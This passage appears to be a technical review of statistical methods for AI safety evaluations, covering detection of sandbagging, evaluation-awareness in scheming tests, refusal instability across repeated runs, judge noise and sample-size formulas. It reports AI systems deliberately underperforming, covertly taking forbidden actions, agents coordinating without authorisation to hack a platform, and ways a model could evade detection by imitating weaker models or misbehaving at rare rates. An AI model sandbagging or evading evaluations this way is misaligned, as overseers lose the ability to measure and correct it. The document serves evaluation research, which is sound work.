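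*Propensities Please* (2026) uses a stricter method. It trains models on synthetic documents about a fictional dangerous-capability test and puts a note before each question. According to the note, the model has answered ten questions correctly so far, and developers will remove the capability from any model that gets more than ten right. A wrong answer counts as sandbagging only if the same model answered the question correctly without the note and a judge that reads the whole transcript, including the reasoning, finds that the model answered wrongly on purpose.

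Both requirements are useful, but neither is enough alone. A model that solves a question in 70% of runs could pass it without the note and still have a 30% chance of failing it with the note, even if the note has no effect. The judge reduces this problem when the trace mentions the plan. Repeated runs without the note would also help by showing which questions the model answers reliably. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers can't treat wrong answers as examples of lying, since models can easily be mistaken.

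Comparing a model with itself is safer than comparing it with other models. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested detectors trained to recognise deceptive text from its embeddings. The detectors had learned to recognise which model wrote the text, so they caught 89% of sandbagging in a test that mixed texts from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model.

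### What happened in two such comparisons

One researcher tried the comparison with biosecurity questions, writing each in a formal style that resembled an evaluation and in a casual style with informal spelling and punctuation. The researcher used a system prompt to instruct three frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to answer wrongly if a question looked like a capability test. Their accuracy was more than 50% lower on the formal versions.

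The experiment had good controls. Without the instruction, the models did about equally well on both versions, so the wording alone doesn't explain the gap. When the researcher labelled the casual questions as part of an evaluation, accuracy fell by at least 50% there too, which suggests the models had not often treated the unlabelled ones as a test. But the models sandbagged only when explicitly instructed to, and the instruction named the cue that the researcher varied. A model with its own reason to sandbag might respond to another cue, or treat both versions as tests.

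In a separate set of experiments on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal while appearing to comply, agents with no instruction to underperform took a forbidden action about equally often whether a memo described their situation as an evaluation or as real use. Across many variations of the set-up, the two rates were nearly always within a couple of percentage points of each other. The largest exception was a 27-point difference for a Claude Opus model, but it was based on only five runs per condition, wasn't statistically significant and did not recur.

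Scoring errors were a bigger problem than chance. OpenAI's o1 appeared to have a 40-point gap until the researchers read the transcripts and found that a scoring program had counted a file that was empty from the start as a violation. Of the 712 runs affected by the error, 676 were false alarms. More runs can't correct this kind of error and would only have made the false result look more certain.

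The opposite error also occurred. In a scenario where developers were about to deploy a harmful successor model, an automatic detector flagged secret action by Claude Opus 4.6 in 12% of 60 runs. The model responded in every run, usually by objecting openly in its report, but the detector counted only secret actions. An evaluator who relied on it would have concluded that the model was mostly indifferent to the harm.

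A gap of zero may mean that the model has no hidden strategy, or that it believed both versions were tests. Models wrote that they might be under evaluation in 60% to 87% of runs when the memo openly mentioned monitoring, and in 0% to 40% when the memo was more realistic. The behavioural gap stayed at zero in both cases, which makes it less likely that obvious testing caused the result. The comparison can also miss a strategy with an unexpected trigger. If a developer trains a model to underperform unless the prompt contains a secret password, the model will give equally bad answers to formal and casual questions that lack the password.

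### Do pretended failures vary more than real ones?

*Same Question, Different Lies* proposes a consistency test called Cross-Context Consistency, or C³, which needs no access to the model's internals and no examples of sandbagging. The evaluator asks the same question in several ways, converts the responses into embeddings and averages the distances between them. A large average distance is a sign of sandbagging. The idea is that a model that doesn't know the answer is confused in similar ways each time, whereas a model that is pretending must keep choosing how to appear weak, and its choices don't match. The paper reports that C³ detected models instructed or fine-tuned to sandbag where other black-box methods failed.

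This reasoning conflicts with the idea behind semantic entropy, that scattered answers are a sign of missing knowledge. Each may be right about different failures, so an evaluator needs to rule out confabulation before treating inconsistency as evidence of sandbagging.

Fragile knowledge is another innocent explanation. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared the share of questions that models answered correctly in at least one paraphrase with the share they answered correctly in every paraphrase. The gap was often substantial, though the models weren't sandbagging. It tended to be widest for models of intermediate ability, so C³ may be most likely to give false positives for those models.

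A sandbagger could also avoid inconsistent choices by copying a weaker model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which a red team trained five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and a blue team had to identify the sandbaggers. The red team found that sandbagging was harder to detect when a model learned to imitate a weaker model's outputs than when it learned from instructions to underperform. If the imitation is good, the sandbagger should be about as consistent as the weaker model, so C³ would have little to detect.

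In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to examine transcripts, try different prompts and read the models' internal activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly accused all three honest models, partly because the red team had given them odd but harmless habits such as using double negatives.

### Scores below guessing

A score far below guessing is stronger evidence than inconsistency, because a model that knows nothing about the answers should do about as well as a guesser. On 200 questions with four options each, guessing gives 50 right answers on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200\times0.25\times0.75}\approx6.1$. A model that gets only 20 right (10%) is 4.9 standard deviations below that average. A guesser would score 20 or lower less than once in ten million tests.

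The model could not avoid the right answers so often without information about which ones they are. If it avoids every answer it knows and guesses the rest, a score of 10% means it knows about 60% of the answers, since guessing on the other 40% would earn it the 10%. Neuropsychologists use the same reasoning to identify people who fake an impairment.

This argument depends on the pattern across many questions. Suppose a model never picks the right option in 20 runs of one question. Guessing would produce that result only 0.3% of the time, but a misconception would produce it every time. A test full of popular misconceptions or a faulty answer key could even push an honest model's total score below chance. The evaluator should therefore check whether the low score disappears under another prompt.

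In practice, sandbagging models often don't score below chance. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli used questions with ten options, so guessing would score 10%. The table gives the results for economics.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6% | 54.8% | 2.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 52.2% | 51.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.2% | 30.0% | 24.7% |

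When the models were told to underperform, none of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Qwen and Phi could avoid right answers, since they did so when Cacioli asked for the least likely option, but they mostly ignored the vaguer instruction to underperform.

Llama did follow the instruction to underperform, but by favouring the letters E and F instead of avoiding right answers. On physics questions whose right answer was E, this instruction raised its accuracy by 33 percentage points. In the later study with rotated options, accuracy was 72.1% when the right answer was in position E and 4.3% in position A, compared with 38.0% overall for honest answers.

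Such a shift towards particular letters could be a warning sign, and an evaluator can measure it from the answers alone. However, Cacioli found it in only one small model under one explicit instruction, and other high-pressure prompts might cause the same shift without sandbagging. A more capable model could also choose its wrong answers by their content, which would avoid this pattern.

A capable sandbagger doesn't need to score below chance. *AI Sandbagging* showed that researchers can prompt or train models to aim for specific scores. A model that knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test would score about 70% if it tried and guessed the rest. If it aimed for 40% instead, it would hide much of its ability and still score above the 25% expected from guessing. Evaluators can therefore treat a score far below chance as strong evidence of hidden knowledge, but they can't conclude much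 about a model's honesty from a score above chance.

### Adding noise to the network

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) look for hidden ability by adding small amounts of random noise to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and testing it at several noise levels. An ordinary model gets worse as the noise increases, but a sandbagging model can get better, probably because the noise disrupts whatever makes it underperform while leaving much of its ability intact.

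The method worked across several model designs, sizes and kinds of sandbagging. It also recovered the full performance of Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, in a setting where the model underperformed without being instructed to. This result is especially useful because much of the other evidence comes from models that were instructed to underperform.

Resampling draws more outputs from the same model, while noise injection alters the model's weights and so changes its output probabilities. If a sandbagging model gives the right answer in 5% of runs, a thousand runs will only give a more precise estimate of that rate, though the right answers can still reveal a hidden ability if luck can't explain them. Adding noise to the weights may raise the rate well above 5%.

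An evaluator who tries many noise settings also needs to allow for luck. Suppose a model's true score on a 200-question test is 25% and noise doesn't change it. Each measured score would have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and the best of 20 settings would score about 31% on average. The evaluator should retest the best setting on new questions before treating the improvement as real.

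The method requires access to the weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have. Taylor and colleagues tried a version of it, which they call fuzzing, only after their contest had ended and the teams knew which models were sandbagging. It showed some promise, but they found no strong evidence that it would have let the blue team win. A model that doesn't improve under noise may also still be sandbagging, because the noise may damage its ability before it disrupts the sandbagging.

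Training worked better in the contest. When the blue team trained each model on a single correct example from the test, every sandbagging model regained its full performance. Some honest models improved too, and the blue team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training to remove possible sandbagging, but it is less reliable for proving that a model was sandbagging. The password-locked models may also have been easier to restore than a model that sandbags strategically.

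### Can models randomise on purpose?

A model that could control its own randomness would be harder to catch. It might imitate an unreliable skill by failing in a chosen share of runs, or misbehave so rarely that a normal evaluation would probably miss it. Because the runs are independent, the model would have to choose at random in each one, with the right probability.

Language models are poor at choosing at random. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at random, with equal probability, and repeated the request 1,024 times. An attacker who knew how often a model inspected each server could target the one it inspected least. This attack would succeed 75% of the time against a model that chose evenly, but between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time against the models tested, which means each model almost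 never inspected at least one server.

The failures were similar for simple numbers. When Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3 to choose a number from 1 to 100 without written reasoning, it always chose 42. Changing the temperature and other sampling settings didn't fix the problem, and neither did reasoning. Further training may make it worse. When asked for a random digit, the reasoning version of a small OLMo model gave one digit a probability of 69%, compared with 13% in the base version. The larger models could turn a random number supplied in the prompt into a choice with the right probabilities, so the difficulty is mainly in producing the randomness.

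A model that planned to misbehave in 10% of runs could therefore end up misbehaving in nearly all runs or nearly none. Ordinary token sampling would still make some outcomes vary, but at a rate the model hadn't chosen. These results make it less likely that a variable outcome, such as the near-even split on the résumé prompts, reflects deliberate randomisation. For current models, they also weaken the objection that a strategic model could randomise its failures to make them look incoherent.

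Repeated sampling can miss strategic behaviour that is rare. If a model misbehaved once in 10,000 runs, an evaluation of 1,000 runs would miss it about 90% of the time. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) found that some frontier models can take an action at a very low target rate, although the successful strategies required written reasoning that a monitor could currently detect.

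### When agents are in contact

The estimate of 490 runs per version assumes independent runs, but agents that share information can affect one another's results. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research into a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents ran in separate sandboxes but communicated without authorisation and coordinated over several days.

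An evaluator can't treat 1,200 such agents as 1,200 independent runs. If the outcomes of any two agents have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ agents provide about as much information about the average rate as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. Even with a correlation of only 0.01, which is an illustration and not an estimate from the incident, 1,200 agents would be worth about 92 runs.

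Agents may also agree because they have been in contact. If one agent finds a way to cheat and the others copy it, they may all fail in the same way, though most would never have found the method alone. To measure how often a single agent would cheat, an evaluator has to start each run from a clean state and check that no files, messages or memory can pass between runs. If the agents have already been in contact, the whole group counts as one run.

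## How often does a safety verdict change when the test is run again?

Many safety tests still run each prompt only once. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models decline requests, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, and collected one response per prompt from each model. A single response can't show whether a model that refused a prompt would refuse it again.

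Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested this on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The 876 prompts came from AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections of harmful requests, and none contained text designed to get round a refusal. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, giving 70,080 responses. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, partial help with caveats, or compliance.

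Over all 20 runs, the label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. These runs varied both the seed and the temperature. The other columns of the table show the effect of changing only the seed, using five runs at a fixed temperature.

| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
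| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

### Flip rate and stability index

These percentages are flip rates, and adding runs can raise a flip rate but never lower it, because a single differing label counts as a flip. The last column is therefore higher partly because it covers four times as many runs. For the same reason, flip rates from studies with different numbers of runs aren't comparable.

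Larsen's other measure, the Safety Stability Index, gives less weight to a single stray label. If $n_c$ of the $N$ responses to prompt $p$ have label $c$, then

$$\text{SSI}(p)=\frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

The index is the share of runs that received the most common safety label, like the vote share in self-consistency. One request for copyrighted content drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 compliant ones, so its index was 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8, and 6.7% to 12.0% of requests were unstable, depending on the model.

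The average index is also the chance that a randomly chosen run gives its request's most common label. For Llama at temperature 1.0 it was 0.926, so a single run gave a minority label only about 7% of the time, even though almost a quarter of the requests had a label that flipped at least once in five runs.

Many flips involve the partial label. The average flip rate over the four models is 24.9%, but it falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. The 11.4% figure is the most relevant for someone worried about a failed safeguard, because it counts only requests that a model fully complied with in some runs but not in others.

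### Which requests flip

Instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found 112 of this kind. Their average index was 0.568, and about 100 were unstable. Under a second judge, Llama had about 125 unstable requests in the whole set, so copyright probably accounts for most of the serious instability. Larsen suggests that models are uncertain whether reproducing protected text counts as harm.

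The headline figure therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of requests for grave harm get unstable verdicts. None of the 15 self-harm requests was unstable, although with so few requests the true share could still be as high as 18%. Requests containing words such as "bomb" or "kill" were slightly more stable than others. Instability is more of a concern for hacking, where 22% of the 118 requests were unstable.

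Each model was less stable on the requests it complied with more often, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. Larsen takes this as a sign that models give inconsistent responses to borderline requests. But some of the correlation is unavoidable because the models refused in 78.5% to 92.5% of runs. Most perfectly stable requests are therefore ones that a model always refused, and any compliance with one of these would lower its stability index.

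Larsen also warns that an attacker could repeat a request until the model complies. For the 454 combinations of request and model with at least one compliant response, the median expected number of attempts was two. An expected wait of two attempts means a compliance rate of 50%, so in half of these combinations the model complied at least half of the time. The main problem in those cases is that the safeguard is weak, more than that it is unstable.

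### How much of the variation comes from the judge?

At temperature zero the seed does not affect which token the decoder picks, so it cannot explain the flips in the table's first column. Rounding differences in the hardware explain some of them. Llama produced the same text with all five seeds on 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so on only 17.6%.

When a model gives identical responses to a request, any difference in their labels must come from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to 154 requests, and the judge's labels differed on nine of them. For Llama, this happened on one request out of 643. The judge therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero, and possibly many more. If it were equally inconsistent on the rest of Qwen's responses, it would produce about 51 flips. This estimate is rough because the remaining responses may be easier or harder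 to label. The judge also ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably added noise that an evaluator could avoid.

An evaluator can run the same check deliberately by saving every output and having the judge label it twice. Let $d_{\text{same}}$ be how often two labels of the same output differ, and $d_{\text{diff}}$ how often the labels of outputs from two separate runs of the same prompt differ. For a yes-or-no label,

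$$\text{judge's share of the variance}=\frac{d_{\text{same}}}{d_{\text{diff}}}$$

If the two rates are 3% and 10%, the judge accounts for 30% of the variance and the model for the other 70%.

Relabelling reveals only inconsistency. A judge that always mistakes a hedged answer for a refusal would pass the test perfectly, so a second judge is useful too. Larsen had Llama 3.1 70B label the responses of two of the models, and it agreed with Claude on 89.1% of 35,005 responses. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

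$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each judge assigned its labels at random in the same proportions. Both judges labelled most responses as refusals, so they would agree about 71% of the time by chance, and kappa is 0.62.

Larsen describes this as substantial agreement, but most of it is on refusals. At least one judge labelled 3,453 responses as compliance, and both did so for only 1,417 (41%). Claude labelled 940 responses as compliance that the Llama judge labelled as refusals, and these responses matter most in a safety evaluation.

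When Larsen kept only the responses on which the judges agreed, the flip rate for these two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen cautions against attributing the whole drop to judge noise, because inconsistent models tend to produce borderline answers, which judges tend to disagree about. Discarding those answers removes real variation as well as judging errors.

Noise probably varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Different judges also disagreed on the same input.

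### Asking the same thing a hundred times

Five seeds per temperature are too few to measure a rare failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sampled up to 100 responses per prompt from four models. The test used about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark of risks named in regulations and policies. At temperature zero, in a conventional test with three runs per prompt, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. With 100 runs per prompt at the same temperature, 19.5% of Gemma's responses failed, compared with 7.8% of GPT-OSS's.

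| Label | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| No explicit refusal | 14.1% | 0.5% |
| Gibberish | 0% | 6.1% |
| All failures | 19.5% | 7.8% |

A response could fail without being dangerous. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were incoherent text. The judge was also instructed to fail any response that did not explicitly refuse a harmful request, even if the response was safe or academic in tone. Gemma failed 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS under the full definition, 4.2 times as often if only harmful responses count, and 11 times as often if all failures except plain gibberish count.

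The definition also affects comparisons between temperatures. GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature zero to about 3% at 0.8. Harmful answers and missing refusals made up less than two percentage points of the rate at temperature zero, so most of the improvement must have come from fewer incoherent responses.

The gap between the near-perfect scores and these failure rates must come from some difference between the two tests other than the number of runs, perhaps the scoring. Both tests used the same prompts and temperature, and three runs per prompt should give the same average as 100, only less precisely. The conventional test awards 1 point for a safe response, half a point for a missing refusal and nothing for harm or gibberish. Scoring the labels from the 100 runs this way would give Gemma about 0.88 and GPT-OSS about 0.92.

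A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), supports this reading. Its three-run test found failure rates of about 7% to 11% for three models and 31.9% for the fourth, so three runs were enough to show a large difference. The paper acknowledges that its benchmark scores and failure rates are not directly equivalent. It also reports that failure rates rose with more sampling, but more sampling tends to raise the share of prompts with at least one failure, not the average failure rate. Broadwater's data are good evidence that intermittent failures persist at temperature zero, but weaker evidence that shallow testing hides differences between models.

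*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly such results depend on the judge. The researchers sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older model, 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8. The requests were worded plainly, with no attempt to trick the model. A request counted as a success for the attacker if at least one of its 100 responses did.

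- A program that looked for refusal phrases counted successes on 100% of requests.
- A trained classifier counted 80%.
- Qwen3-30B, following detailed scoring instructions, counted 50%.
- An informal reading by one of the researchers gave about 42%.

Some incoherent responses passed the first check because they contained words from the request and no refusal phrase. Picking the best of 100 responses also magnifies a judge's mistakes, because the whole request counts as a success if even one refusal is wrongly flagged.

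When the researchers sent each request only once, all three automatic methods counted no successes. This is compatible with the 50% figure. If half of the requests succeed in 3% of runs and the others never do, a single pass through all 50 would find no successes 47% of the time, but 100 passes would expose 95% of the vulnerable requests.

The choice of judge matters as much when researchers compare deliberate attacks. Across eight attack methods and three models, the average success rate was 68.3% with the phrase search, 20.0% with the classifier and 26.8% with Qwen3-30B. The classifier was stricter than Qwen3-30B on some methods and more lenient on others, so no fixed correction would make the figures comparable. Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the complete experiment, so they couldn't report how much these percentages vary from run to run.

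### Does reasoning before a refusal make it more stable?

A reasoning model can decide whether to refuse or comply anywhere in its trace, while a model that answers immediately has to commit in its first few words. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) generated five traces for each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, and then five final responses from each trace. A judge scored every response from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the trace influences the decision, responses that share a trace should vary less than responses that share only a prompt.

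| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, same prompt | Standard deviation, same trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of the drop would occur even if the trace had no effect. If one of a prompt's 25 responses complies fully and the rest refuse, the standard deviation is 0.196 over all 25 but averages 0.08 within the groups of five. Individual prompts give better evidence that the trace matters. On a request for help with identity theft, three of the Llama-based model's traces led to refusal every time and two led to full compliance every time.

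For that model, the first sentence of the trace often determined the score. When the trace began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" commit the crime, the average score over 15 continuations was 0.98, compared with 0 when it began by noting that "someone is asking me" how to do so. However, another opening with "I'm trying to figure out" scored only 0.18. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on the Qwen-based model, which had learned from the same larger DeepSeek model.

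GPT-OSS-20B reached its decision more gradually. Its developers had trained it to reason about safety policies, and it varied least of the four models, which may suggest that such training makes refusals more stable. But it also refused most often, and a model that nearly always refuses has little room to vary. The study had no non-reasoning version of each model for comparison, so it shows where variation arises but not whether reasoning reduces it.

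Reasoning also gives evaluators a second text to judge. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a trace from Qwen3-8B that sets out ways to evade drug detection before the final response refuses to help. An evaluator would call that run safe based on the response alone, but not based on the trace. Labels for traces are also likely to contain more errors. Wu and colleagues tested 18 guardrail models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, and 14 did worst on reasoning traces.

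### Do the results hold for larger models and agents?

Larsen leaves open whether larger models are as unstable. The closest evidence on recent commercial models comes from tests of agents. In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user press an agent to break a rule, for example by sending a confidential report to an outsider without approval. They repeated each combination of scenario and attack up to ten times and counted the combinations in which the agent broke the rule at least once.

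| Model | One run | Three runs | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13% | 22% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 35% | 51% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 59% | 74% | 87% |

The difference between the first and last columns shows that at least 8% of combinations had mixed results for GPT-5.6 Sol, and at least 13% for Claude Opus 4.6. These shares measure something different from the flip rates of Larsen's small models, though the numbers look similar. The simulated user adapts each message to the agent's last reply, so two runs can soon contain different prompts, and some of the variation comes from the user.

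The failures were concentrated in certain situations. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a 3% chance of failing in every combination, ten runs would have exposed failures in 26% of them, rather than the 11% observed. One run ranked all 13 models in the study in the same order as ten runs did, but it greatly understated how many situations could lead to a failure.

Other agent studies report overall results that changed little between runs. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) repeated part of its test on OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4 and found the overall rate of unsafe outcomes relatively stable. *PASTABench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell when to interrupt an unsafe agent, ran seven open models eight times on 1,139 cases at a temperature of 0.7. Most scores had a standard deviation below one percentage point, and the largest was 1.22 points.

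As with capability benchmarks, the overall score can stay about the same across runs even when many individual verdicts change. An evaluator can therefore trust the overall score from one run of a large test, but can't tell much from it about whether the model would handle a particular request the same way again.

The exact flip rates from small models probably don't apply to larger ones, since they differ between models of similar size and depend on the judge, the temperature and the share of copyright requests. But a single run tends to miss failures in larger models too, and it misses a larger share of them in safer models. Ten runs exposed 1.5 times as many vulnerable situations as one run for Mistral Large 3, and 3.7 times as many for GPT-5.6 Sol.

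## How many runs does a safety evaluation need, and what should it report?

Larsen and Broadwater adjust the number of runs to the temperature in opposite directions because they measure different things. Larsen wants to find the label that most runs would get. Labels vary less at low temperatures, so Larsen recommends one run per prompt under greedy decoding, three at a low temperature and more at higher ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the verdict from many runs 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Broadwater used 100 runs per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8, looking for occasional failures and expecting them to appear sooner when sampling is more random.

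Neither plan works for the other's purpose. If a model refuses in most runs but gives a harmful answer in 5%, three runs will usually find the right majority label and miss the harm. Broadwater's cut from 100 runs to 20 also seems too steep. In a calibration test, the failure rate rose only from about 5.5% at temperature zero to 7.6% at 1.0. At the higher rate, an evaluator needs about 72 runs to have the same chance of seeing a failure as in 100 runs at the lower rate.

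The number of runs a safety evaluation needs depends on whether the evaluator wants to estimate an average failure rate, compare two models or set an upper limit on the rate of a rare failure.

### Estimating an average

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts in a test as a random sample from all the prompts that the evaluator could have used. The measured average would have been different with other prompts, and also with other runs of the same prompts. With $n$ prompts and $k$ runs of each, the standard error, which is the typical size of the resulting error, is

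$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{between}}+V_{\text{within}}/k}{n}}$$

where $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the true failure rates across prompts, and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between runs of one prompt, averaged over the prompts. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate.

Suppose a model fails in 20% of runs on average, with a between-prompt variance of 0.06 and a within-prompt variance of 0.10.

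| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, 1 run each | 200 | 2.8 points |
| 200 prompts, 5 runs each | 1,000 | 2.0 points |
| 200 prompts, unlimited runs | – | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 prompts, 1 run each | 1,000 | 1.3 points |

More runs can't bring the error below 1.7 points, because they don't make the 200 prompts any more representative. An evaluator with a budget of 1,000 runs and plenty of suitable prompts should run 1,000 prompts once each.

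Good safety prompts can be expensive, though, especially if experts have to write and check them. If a new prompt costs as much as $c$ runs, a standard result from survey sampling gives the best number of runs per prompt as

$$k^*=\sqrt{c\,\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{V_{\text{between}}}}$$

In the example, this is about one run if a prompt costs the same as a run, and ten if a prompt costs 60 times as much. The evaluator can estimate both variances from a small pilot that runs each prompt several times.

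It is easy to underestimate the standard error when prompts have several runs. Treating 1,000 results from 200 prompts as independent gives 1.3 points instead of 2.0. Miller's solution is to average each prompt's runs and calculate the standard error from the 200 averages. For the same purpose, *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) draws 5,000 random sets of prompts from the test, allowing repeats within a set and keeping each prompt's three responses together. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

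Prompts can also come in related groups, such as several paraphrases of one request. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for the groups, compared with 0.44 when treating the questions as independent. Adding five paraphrases of every request therefore gives an evaluator much less information than adding the same number of unrelated prompts would.

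All this assumes that the evaluator wants to generalise to other prompts. If only these 200 matter, for example because a contract lists them, the between-prompt variance drops out of the formula, and five runs of each give a standard error of 1.0 point. In the announcement *New Report*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that common analyses can conflate different notions of performance. In the publication being announced, NIST tested 22 models on three benchmarks and recommends explicit statistical models, which can also estimate each item's difficulty and how much of the variance comes from each source.

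### Comparing two models

Two models often fail on the same prompts. If both take the same test, an evaluator can pair their scores, subtracting one from the other on each prompt, so that the shared difficulty cancels out. Suppose a second model has the same variances as the first, and the two models' failure rates have a correlation of 0.5 across the 200 prompts. Pairing then reduces the standard error of the difference from 4.0 to 3.6 points with one run per prompt, and from 2.8 to 2.2 points with five.

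Extra runs help more in a paired comparison than in estimating one model's average. Pairing removes some of the variance between prompts but none of the variance between runs, so variance between runs makes up a larger share of the remaining variance.

A true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors for an evaluation to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. In the paired example, that means 10 points with one run per prompt and 6 with five. In Miller's similar calculation for a test of 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 969 questions under Miller's assumptions, even if the models' answers never varied between runs. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary* (2024) describes a way to choose the number of items and the number of responses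 per item together, before collecting the full data.

### Putting a limit on a rare failure

If a model fails with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in $k$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| True failure rate | 1 run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
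| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If the true failure rate is 1%, more than a third of evaluators who ran the prompt 100 times would see nothing wrong.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when no run fails. The chance of $k$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^k$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives approximately $3/k$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs without a failure.

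Evaluators usually run each prompt far fewer times than that. *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, ran each task four times under attack. It counted only tasks where the agent also succeeded in all four runs of a matching capability test, so that an agent wouldn't look safe just because it couldn't do the work. The paper cautions that zero failures in four runs does not establish that an agent is safe on a task. The agent could still fail in up to 53% of runs, based on the exact limit, which is more accurate than the rule of three for such a small sample.

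### Failures concentrated in a few prompts

An average failure rate can hide the most dangerous prompts. Suppose one model fails in 1% of runs on each of 200 prompts, while another fails in half of its runs on four of those prompts and never on the rest. Both have an average failure rate of 1%, and both will show about two failures if the evaluator runs each prompt once. With ten runs per prompt, each will show about 20 failures. The first model's failures will be spread over about 19 prompts, but the second's will all be on the same four, and anyone who finds one of those four can get a harmful answer in about two attempts. Repeated runs are therefore useful for finding the prompts on which a model fails often, even when adding prompts would give a better estimate of the average.

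The rule of three also gives too low a limit if it is applied to runs when failures are concentrated in a few prompts. Suppose a model always fails on 5% of prompts and never fails on the others. An evaluator picks 30 prompts at random, runs each ten times and sees no failures in 300 runs. If the runs were independent, a model with a 5% failure rate would pass all 300 about once in five million tests. But the evaluator has tested only 30 different prompts, so the chance of seeing no failures is 21%. Applying the rule to the 300 runs would put the upper limit on the average failure rate over all prompts at 1%, but a safe limit is about 10%, which comes from applying it to the 30 prompts.

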